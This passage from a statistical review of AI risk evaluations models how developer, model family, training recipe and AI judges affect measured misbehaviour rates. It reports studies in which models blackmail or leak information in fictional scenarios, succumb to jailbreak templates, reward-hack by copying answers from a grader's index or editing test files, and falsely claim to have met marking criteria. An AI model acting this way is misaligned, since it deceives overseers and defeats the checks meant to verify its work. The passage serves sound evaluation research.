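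Linguists have the same problem with language families. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, points out that a family effect treats Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese, since all three are Indo-European. A family effect also treats the languages within every family as equally closely related, although the Mongolic languages began to diverge 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago.

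Biologists who compare species use a tree of descent instead, and linguists have adopted the method. The regression assumes that a trait changes at random along each branch of the tree, with a pull back towards a long-run average. The covariance between two members of the tree is then

covariance = s² × e^(−λt)

where *s*² is the variance of the effect, *t* is the length of the path between them along the tree, and λ sets how quickly the resemblance fades.

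Suppose a developer trains model B from model A, and later trains model C from B with many more changes. The path from A to B is 0.5 units long and the path from B to C is 1.5. With *s* = 0.6 and λ = 0.5 (all invented numbers), the covariance matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The diagonal gives each model's variance. If B's effect is known to be +0.8, the best estimate of C's effect is 0.17/0.36 × 0.8, or about +0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The estimate would have been +0.8 with a shared family label and zero with separate labels.

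In studies of 422 and 1,182 languages, Jäger compared regressions with no grouping, with family effects, and with both family effects and a tree. In both studies, the regression with the tree gave the best predictions for languages left out of the fit. But family effects alone, which use only simple labels, closed about 78% of the gap between no grouping and the tree.

In the larger study, languages with more speakers tend to have more speech sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if every language counts as independent. When the correlation is measured along the branches of the language tree, it is −0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The pattern comes from differences between language families. A slope relating risk rates to capability could mislead in the same way, because risk rates could be higher in model families that happen to be more capable without rising as any one family improves.

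### Inferring the tree

Developers do not always publish which model was derived from which, but an analyst can estimate it from the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with a method borrowed from genetics. It samples 32 continuations of each of 128 text openings from every model and compares the first four characters. Models that often continue in the same way get a high similarity score, and the distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their score. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from the distances.

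The trees covered 111 open and 45 closed models and largely grouped them by family. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree's branching matched the documented history. Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fit, and the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average. They used the distances as predictors rather than in a covariance, but converting them to one is easy, because the formula above with λ = 1 turns each distance back into the similarity score.

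The method has two weaknesses here. The algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch, although parent models such as Mistral 7B are still in use and belong at the branching points. Chat services also add hidden text to the prompt, which distorts the distances for most closed models.

*LLM DNA* compares models by their whole answers to 600 prompts. It turns each model's answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then compresses these into one short vector per model. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could use these short vectors to distinguish documented relatives from random pairs of models. The best version scored 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was small because only a fifth of the 83 related and 83 random pairs were held back for it.

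These distances are a poor measure of how much later training a model has had. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on ten mathematics examples, it moved 0.69 units from the original, and with 10,000 examples it moved only 0.80. Models can also give similar everyday answers but differ in how often they cheat, so a tree does not replace the recipe term. The prompts used to build the tree should not come from the risk test, or the same behaviour would count as both predictor and outcome.

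No published risk regression appears to use a descent tree. With a few dozen models, λ would be hard to estimate, and the linguistic results suggest that labels capture most of the benefit. An analyst could start with labels and then use a tree of documented descent to check whether the prediction for the new release depends on the labels.

### Test items and judges

Some scenarios lead nearly every model to misbehave and others almost none. If all the models face the same scenarios, scenario is another crossed effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, because a hard question lowers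 every model's score and the shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Leaving out the question effect lost as much precision as discarding about a third of the questions.

In the mathematics study, the spread between question templates was 1.21, almost as large as the spread between families. Going from 10 to 20 versions of each template reduced the standard error of a score by only 3%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add new scenarios before adding repeats.

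An item effect assumes that an item is equally hard, or equally tempting, for every model. This assumption can be badly wrong. For example, Apertus 70B solved 23% of the English problems, compared with the 75% expected from its size and the language. Enevoldsen and colleagues include a model-by-language effect for cases like this, and a risk regression could include an effect for each combination of model and scenario type.

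Many safety tests use an AI judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the harmful behaviour occurred. Judges differ in strictness, and on one safety benchmark judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The regression can include a judge effect alongside the item effect.

If one judge scores every run, its strictness becomes part of *a*, and comparisons between models are still fair as long as it treats them all alike. But if an analyst combines results from developers that each used their own judge, differences in strictness will look like developer effects. For example, a judge that is stricter by 0.5 in log-odds turns a rate of 5% into 8%. To separate the two effects, at least some judges have to score models from several developers. This also makes it possible to check whether a judge is lenient towards models from its own company. When several judges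 score the same run, the regression also needs an effect for the run, because verdicts on the same run are not independent.

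## How much do risk rates differ between developers at equal capability?

Developers seem to differ widely on some harmful behaviours and very little on others. No published study appears to give σd, the developer spread in log-odds, for any risk rate. The closest evidence is an audit by Wang and colleagues, who adjusted for exam scores and found that the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in one kind of misbehaviour and more than half in another. Most studies of other behaviours did not adjust for capability, and they measured developer differences in ways that are hard to compare.

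### An audit of 41 models

Wang and colleagues began with 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 they added more, which gave them 41 models from 12 organisations with usable exam scores. To measure capability, they tested the models themselves on 500 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions under the same conditions, instead of using the companies' published scores.

They then measured two kinds of misbehaviour. For misalignment, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. For jailbreaks, each model received 50 forbidden requests in three published templates designed to get round safety training. GPT-4o judged the answers, and both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

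Models with similar exam scores sometimes behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini blackmailed or leaked in 1% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V3 in 81%. The standard error for each model was at most 5 percentage points, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. But comparing one model from each company can't show whether the differences are typical of the companies' models or specific to these three.

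Wang and colleagues compared the seven organisations with at least three models each, 33 models in total. They predicted each model's safety rank from its capability rank, then calculated the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. For misalignment, 51% of the variation in these differences was between organisations. For jailbreaks, it was 67%.

Part of that is expected by chance, because sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would give about 19% on average. The effect size ε² (epsilon squared), which corrects for this, was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks.

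The difference between developers remained when Wang and colleagues left out each organisation in turn. The effect size ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Without Anthropic, whose models had nearly perfect safety scores, it was 0.27 for misalignment and 0.54 for jailbreaks.

This check matters because a single company can make it look as if developers differ across the whole field. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before making choices. The reasoning of models from different companies was 1.33 times as far apart as that of models from the same company, but the ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic's models.

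Wang and colleagues' effect sizes describe ranks, whereas a regression needs a spread in log-odds. A rough conversion is possible. The standard deviation between models was 26 percentage points for misalignment and 28.5 for jailbreaks. For rates centred on 50%, that is about 1.4 and 1.7 in log-odds. If 34% and 57% of the variance lies between developers, then:

- σd for misalignment ≈ 1.4 × √0.34 ≈ 0.8
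- σd for jailbreaks ≈ 1.7 × √0.57 ≈ 1.3

If the expected rate is 20%, a developer one standard deviation worse than average would then have a rate of about 36% for misalignment or 48% for jailbreaks. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the conversion treats a share of the variance in ranks as a share of the variance in log-odds. Still, both values are far larger than an analyst would expect from the narrow prior in HiBayES.

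### Capability within each company

Wang and colleagues also looked at whether a company's more capable models were safer. They calculated a rank correlation for each of the six organisations with at least four models:

| Organisation | Models | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
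| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Weighted average | | +0.26 | −0.14 |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable models resisted jailbreaks better and blackmailed or leaked less often. Alibaba's more capable models also resisted jailbreaks better, but they blackmailed or leaked more often.

Most of these correlations are too uncertain to interpret individually. If capability and safety were unrelated, a developer with four models would still show a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three times out of four. Even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would appear one time in 24. The mixed signs are a reason to try slopes that vary by developer, but four to eight models per developer are too few to estimate those slopes well.

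### How the results moved as the panel grew

Some of the audit's early findings disappeared when Wang and colleagues added models. At first, models that were better at recognising harmless agent records on R-Judge seemed to complete more of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18.

The early result was not unusual for a panel of seven models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even starting from all 18 models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organisation was dropped.

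The link between capability and misalignment also weakened. In the original panel, 21 models had the scores needed for this comparison, and the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and for the 19 added models alone it was +0.07. The intervals are wide, from −0.85 to +0.09 for the original panel and from −0.54 to +0.22 for the larger one. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the change could be due to chance.

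A different mix of companies does not account for the change. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel with the same mix of companies as the original, and the median correlation across these sets was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently from older ones, but the data do not establish this.

For jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34, where a positive value means more capable models were safer. Fitting the capability term to the smaller panel might therefore have given a quite different slope. Developer effects depend on that slope because each one is a distance from the rate the slope predicts.

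Wang and colleagues call all these analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results. The larger panel also includes the models that prompted the question, so it is not an independent test. They list several other limits:

- MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not tool use or planning, so two models with equal scores may not be equally capable agents.
- Each company contributes few models, and some companies' models cover only a narrow range of capability.
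- The scenarios are fictional, and the blackmail and leaking halves of the misalignment test agree only moderately.
- Each model took each test once, through a routing service that did not guarantee a fixed version of the model.

They give no p-value for the organisation effect and do not claim that the company itself causes the difference. Their choice of judge probably matters less here, since a second judge ranked the models almost identically on both tests.

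### Robot plans and recent models

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found large gaps between models of similar ability. They asked 23 models to plan robot tasks with a danger the instructions did not spell out, such as putting down a knife while a child is nearby. A program, not an AI judge, checked whether each plan worked and whether it was safe.

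Five models produced workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks. The share of workable plans that were dangerous was 19% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning on, and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude is about 1.5 in log-odds.

Models from the same company differed almost as much as models from different companies. On a related measure that also counts unworkable plans, GPT-5 avoided danger in 81% of tasks and GPT-5.1 without reasoning in 55%, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the apparent gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore come from which model and reasoning setting were used to represent each company.

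More recent models show similar differences. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6% of checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.8% for Grok 4.7. Grok is the least capable of the three on a general index, so capability alone does not explain the order. But this comparison again includes only one model per company.

### Refusals and harmful answers

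In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. They conclude that both tendencies vary less within model families than across them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The test for a difference between model families gave p = 0.07 for refusals and p = 0.14 for harmful answers, so neither result was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The test statistic for refusals matches a comparison of only six models, three from Meta's Llama family and three from Qwen.

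Llama's refusal rate also varied between versions. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful text about different social groups, it was 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1. The three Qwen models stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. All six models gave harmful answers to at most about 0.1% of toxic prompts, so the two families could not differ much on that measure.

The gaps were larger on OR-Bench's toxic requests. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.7% of them, compared with 0.3% for Llama-3-8B and 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models are similar in size, which roughly controls for capability, but Al Hasan and Biswas did not adjust for capability directly.

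The harmful-answer rates also depend on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas used one judge from Meta and one from Alibaba. The judges' refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-answer rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's judge found harmful answers in 0.11% of cases and Alibaba's in 1.12%. This difference of 2.3 in log-odds is larger than either of the developer spreads estimated above.

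### Medical errors

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 34 models from seven families on 200 radiology questions under six conditions. The models got no help in one condition, could use retrieved articles in others, and read a doctor's explanation of the correct answer in another.

Model family accounted for 8% of the variance in high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient, while the condition accounted for 45%. For dangerous overconfidence, where a model repeatedly gives the same risky wrong answer, family accounted for 17% of the variance and the condition for 38%.

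Conditions account for a large share of the variance partly because of which ones the study included. The doctor's explanation cut the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, but Wind and colleagues wrote it knowing the answer and do not treat it as a realistic option. Excluding the conditions' share, family accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance in high-risk errors and 27% in overconfidence.

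Even these figures may exaggerate the family effect, because sorting 34 models into seven groups at random would explain about 18% of the variance between models. For high-risk errors, that could be as much as 9% of the total variance, so the observed 8% might be due to chance. For overconfidence, it would be at most about 10% of the total, so the observed 17% is better evidence of a real difference.

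Wind and colleagues call the analysis descriptive because the families also differ in size, architecture and training. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the family effects include differences in capability. A high-risk error may also reflect only a lack of medical knowledge, so these errors are weaker evidence about misalignment than results from a test of blackmail or cheating.

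### Lying and collusion in simulated businesses

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* found much smaller differences between companies. On average, 15.2% of emails from Anthropic's models were misaligned, compared with 11.9% for Google's and 11.2% for OpenAI's. Rates differed far more between models from the same company than between these averages.

Capability didn't explain the differences between models. The study ranked 12 models by the profit each made when it ran a business alone, and the correlation between that rank and the share of misaligned emails was −0.07. Stronger models were also no more likely to mislead weaker ones. Both results held when judges from two other companies labelled the emails.

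With 12 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5, so capability may still have an effect that was too small for the study to detect.

Circumstances had a clearer effect. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low, and 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent a misaligned email. The link with low stock weakened under the other judges. An agent's rate in this simulation therefore depends partly on its competitors, and a developer effect should not include their influence.

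*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) used a regression to predict how much help models gave to would-be criminals. The choice of model had a larger effect than the other factors. Models with weaker safeguards helped more, but there was no clear pattern by size or release date.

### Do models from one company make the same mistakes?

A developer effect treats models from one company as related evidence, and results from exam questions directly support this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

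On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, pairs of models agreed on about 40% of these questions on average. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy, architecture and other factors. It was 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard of 71 models, coming from the same company added 2.2 points to a baseline of about 60%. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants' CVs, the company effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

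Accuracy often mattered more than the company in how often two models agreed. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed roughly 13.5 points more often than an average pair. The most capable models may therefore share weaknesses even when different companies make them.

These are errors of knowledge, so they don't show that models from one company cheat or deceive in the same situations. If the models did, a test that happened to include those situations would exaggerate the company's risk.

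### Why these results cannot be averaged

It might seem natural to average the published effect sizes into one estimate of how much developers matter. But they measure different things:

| Study | Outcome | Groups compared | Adjusted for capability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Blackmail or leaking | 7 organisations | yes | 34% of variance in adjusted ranks |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 7 organisations | yes | 57% of variance in adjusted ranks |
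| Wind and colleagues | High-risk medical errors | 7 families | no | 8% of variance across models and conditions |
| Wind and colleagues | Dangerous overconfidence | 7 families | no | 17% of variance across models and conditions |
| *Emergent Misaligned Communication* | Misaligned emails | 3 companies | no | Standard deviation of 2.2 points between companies, 10.0 within |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Refusing harmless requests | 2 families | no | p = 0.07 |
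| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer on Hugging Face | Pairs of models | yes, for accuracy | 6.6 points more agreement within a company |

The share of variance due to developers depends on what else varies in the study. Suppose the variance in log-odds is 0.36 between developers and 0.25 between individual models. Developers then account for 0.36/0.61, or 59%, of the total. If the study also tests the same models under several conditions, which add a variance of 1.0, the developer share falls to 0.36/1.61, or 22%, even though the differences between developers are just as large.

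Risk rates also depend on the judge. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Unreliable verdicts add noise, which reduces the share of variance that developers appear to explain.

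Developer differences can also change with the test environment. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied the amount of filler detail in its scenarios and counted unauthorised actions. More detail led to more unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models and fewer by Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's. The gap between Anthropic and Meta would therefore depend partly on how much detail a test included.

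A better way to combine the studies would be to get each study's run counts, fit the same regression to each study separately, and compare the estimates of σd. If the estimates were similar, a joint regression could give each developer a separate effect for each test and estimate how strongly those effects are correlated. That would show whether a developer whose models resist jailbreaks well also tends to have low rates of blackmail.

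### What a developer effect may contain

The developer effect combines safety training with any other factors that a company's models share and the regression omits, so a low effect may not be due to good safety training.

Errors in the capability measure can show up as developer effects. Suppose the risk rate rises by 0.5 in log-odds for each standard deviation of skill at using tools, but the regression includes only exam scores as its capability measure. A company whose models are one standard deviation better at using tools than their exam scores suggest would get a developer effect of +0.5, even if its safety training were average.

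The estimated developer effect can also include the effects of the base model and the training recipe. DeepSeek built its R1-32B model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 15.7% of the toxic OR-Bench requests, while Alibaba's own chat model from that base gave none. A regression without a recipe term would attribute this difference to the developers, although the cause may be that DeepSeek trained its model on another model's answers.

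Risk rates also depend on how the models are used. A company may add hidden instructions or filters to its online service that are absent when researchers download an open model. Companies also offer different reasoning settings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, turning reasoning on raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp completed safely by 37 percentage points but lowered it for two Qwen models.

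Scoring can also add to the difference between developers if an AI judge favours its own company's models. Kim and colleagues had AI models grade answers without an answer key and found that these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. This happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A similar bias in a safety test could make one company's models look safer.

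*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found differences between models from the same company and advises against treating the company as a cause of model behaviour. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) looks for tendencies shared by each lab's models. It acknowledges that the lab is not the main source of variation, but argues that these tendencies still matter to an organisation that buys all its AI from one provider, because the organisation will use many of that provider's models over time.

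A developer effect can help predict the risk rate of a company's next release even if its cause is unknown, as long as the company keeps doing much the same things. If the company changes its practices, the prediction can be badly wrong. For example, a developer effect based on Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate would have been far too high for the Claude models that Anthropic released after changing its safety training.

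## Does the way a model is trained change its risk rate?

Training after pretraining can greatly raise or lower a risk rate. The change depends on what the training rewards, what training came before it and the base model. Reinforcement learning raises cheating sharply in some experiments and leaves it near zero in others, so a single coefficient for "reinforcement learning" would hide most of these differences.

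### Matched siblings

Comparing all reasoning models with all chat models is weak evidence about training, because the two groups also come from different companies and base models. Matched siblings share a base model and a developer but differ in later training. Subtracting one sibling's log-odds from the other's gives

difference = b × (x₁ − x₂) + (r₁ − r₂) + (m₁ − m₂)

The general level, the developer effect and the family effect all cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate them. The recipe difference remains, along with any difference in capability and the two models' own deviations.

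Siblings that are successive stages of one training run are harder to interpret because each stage starts from the model the last one produced. A single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences, including two that apply preference tuning and reinforcement learning in opposite orders. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) starts with late-2024 models because many later releases have already had reinforcement learning, which could mask or alter the effect of adding more.

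### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's test of 13 models includes one pair of matched siblings, whose exploit rates differ widely. The four kinds of job in the test are building a data pipeline, finding faults in server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each job has six steps, and the agent uses a command line and Python to do them separately or in chains.

Every task can be done honestly, but shortcuts are available. In one task, the agent has to search a 50 MB log for certain records, but OpenAI's o3 found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. Fixed rules check each run's log for six kinds of exploit, such as editing the scoring script or faking the output of an earlier step. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

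At all four companies, the model with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning had the higher exploit rate:

| Company | Less emphasis | More emphasis | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 13.9% | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 0.9% | o3, 11.8% | 2.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.9% | undefined |

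OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and o4-mini fall between GPT-4o and o3, at 6.8% to 8.4%.

Only the DeepSeek models are a matched pair, and Thaman treats the other three comparisons as correlations. Anthropic's lower-rate model is also its newer one, so better safety training could explain the difference. Even the DeepSeek models differ in their whole post-training pipeline, as Thaman acknowledges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

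### How many runs lie behind the rates?

Thaman counts each step outside the chains as a separate observation. With 40 task instances of six steps each and 35 chains, that suggests 40 × 6 + 35 = 275 observations per model. If each task instance counted only once, there would be 75 observations, and a single exploit would give a rate of 1.3%, more than double V3's.

The published confidence intervals fit the total of 275. Two exploits in 275 give an interval of 0.1% to 2.6%, as published for V3, and 38 in 275 give 10.0% to 18.5%, as published for R1-Zero. The published rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero differ slightly from 2 in 275 (0.7%) and 38 in 275 (13.8%) because they are averages of the rates for the four kinds of job.

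Another problem with those four rates is that V3's 0.4% on the data pipeline would require at least 223 observations of that job, while the stated design gives about 69. Thaman may have used extra runs or weighting that the paper does not describe. The planned release of the execution logs should settle this, but until then 2 and 38 in 275 are best treated as a reconstruction.

### From one pair to a coefficient

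The published DeepSeek rates correspond to log-odds of −5.1 for V3 and −1.8 for R1-Zero. The difference of 3.3 means the odds of an exploit are about 27 times as high for R1-Zero. With the reconstructed counts, the difference is 3.1, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.5. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from V3, which has only two exploits. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates were 3.9% and 22.3%, a log-odds difference of only 2.0, so the effect may also depend on difficulty.

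A regression can use the pair to estimate a recipe coefficient. Suppose the prior for the coefficient is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and individual models vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed difference between the pair has a sampling variance of about 0.53, and variation between individual models adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.50, for a total of 1.03. The weight on the observed difference is therefore 1/(1 + 1.03) = 0.49, and the estimated coefficient is 1.5, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.9.

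More runs of the same two models would reduce the 0.53 but not the 0.50. Only more sibling pairs would reduce that.

One pair also gives no information about how much the effect varies between developers. The difference of 3.1 could be typical of every company, or an average effect of 1.0 plus 2.1 specific to DeepSeek. If the effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 1, the pair's weight would fall to 0.33 and the estimated average effect to 1.0. The other companies' gaps are smaller, but each has a standard error of at least 0.7 and none comes from a matched pair.

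This coefficient also reflects supervised fine-tuning, not just reinforcement learning, because V3 had mainly supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. With a yes-or-no variable for each method, the difference between the two models equals the effect of reinforcement learning minus the effect of fine-tuning. R1-Zero may cheat more partly because it didn't have V3's fine-tuning.

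### What the training rewards

The open OLMo 3 models show that this could account for a lot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7B checkpoints, all from the same base model, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the base model, lowered the rate only to 35.1%, while supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct version lowered it to 3.0%. Those two trained models differ by 2.9 in log-odds, almost as much as R1-Zero and V3, even though reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate. The test measures harmful answers rather than cheating, so it shows only that such a gap can arise without reinforcement learning raising the rate.

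The same study includes five OLMo models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with different data and objectives:

| Focus of the reinforcement learning | Harmful answers | Change from base in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | −1.7 |
| Mix | 20.2% | −0.9 |
| Code | 25.7% | −0.6 |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | −0.2 |
| General | 55.7% | +0.7 |

A yes-or-no variable would treat all five as having the same training.

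At the end of training, OLMo's reasoning version, Think, gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for Instruct. But the gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, when the rates were 8.9% and 3.0%. The two versions were trained on different data throughout, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning training.

Reasoning at test time can also contribute to a gap in risk rate between sibling models. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Switching it on raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.1 to 0.4 in all four.

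For cheating, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It used two models with prior character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. In one impossible coding test, the model trained on assigned rules cheated on 0.5% of the tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning on coding, compared with 52% after reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. For the model trained on rules grounded in values, the rates were 6.4% and 13%. Rewarding cheating therefore increased the log-odds of cheating by 5.4 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, so its effect depended strongly on the earlier training.

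*OPD Before RL* (2026) also found that the training before reinforcement learning matters. It trained models to satisfy written marking criteria, and some learned to claim that they had met the criteria without supplying the content. Phrases suggesting such claims appeared in 75.2% of responses from a model that had ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and in 1.7% from a model that had instead first learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. Phrase matching is a crude measure, but when a judge regraded the flagged responses and gave no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second's barely changed.

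### The sign depends on the harm

A recipe that raises one risk rate can lower another. *SABER* includes results for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. R1, unlike R1-Zero, also had supervised fine-tuning. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour or successful attacks in nine tests:

| Test | What it covers | V3 | R1 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Injected instructions in open-ended tasks | 38.1% | 85.0% | +2.2 |
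| Skill-Inject | Malicious skill files | 43.1% | 69.7% | +1.1 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step requests | 11.9% | 24.4% | +0.9 |
| SABER | Harm in coding projects | 72.4% | 84.7% | +0.7 |
| SafeToolBench | Risky use of tools | 37.6% | 49.5% | +0.5 |
| PrivacyLens | Privacy violations | 54.2% | 41.8% | −0.5 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 22.5% | 14.9% | −0.5 |
| InjecAgent | Injected instructions in tool results | 11.0% | 6.5% | −0.6 |
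| NAAMSE | Attacks refined by automated search | 26.0% | 12.4% | −0.9 |

R1 is worse on five tests and better on four. It is worse on AgentDyn but better on InjecAgent, although both test injected instructions. R1's high rate on AgentDyn may not be due to its recipe, because *SABER* reports 87.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An analyst who fits several tests together should give the recipe a separate effect for each test, as with developer effects.

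Qwen3-235B is another exception to the pattern in Thaman's results. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested its Instruct and Thinking versions on small grid games in which the visible reward can differ from the intended goal. In Boat Race, an agent earns points by stepping on arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. The Thinking version completed laps and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure of the real goal, compared with −9.1 for Instruct. In a box-pushing game, Instruct did better, scoring 34.1 to Thinking's 22.8. These are scores, so they cannot go into a regression on rates, but they are further evidence that the effect of training does not run in a single direction.

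### The same training on different models

Comparing released sibling models rarely shows whether a training recipe would have the same effect on another company's base model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. A run counts as cheating if the test passes but the solution to the original puzzle is wrong, and a program can check this exactly.

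Only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training with the other six, but first fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions, or fewer than 200, involved cheating.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, then passed 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. All three had the same data and training method, so the difference must come from the starting models or from chance in the training runs. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, but they are less comparable because Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights in these two models and trained only a small set of added weights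 in the larger ones.

The effects of the two stages also did not simply add up. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. Neither the contaminated fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning was enough by itself. A regression that only adds the two effects would predict almost no cheating when both are present, so the regression needs an interaction term, an extra effect for the combination.

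Which family looks safer depends on the training data, so the results do not show that Llama models are generally resistant. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used only 2,000 examples but raised the share that cheated to 5%, 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every level, while Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% at the 5% level.

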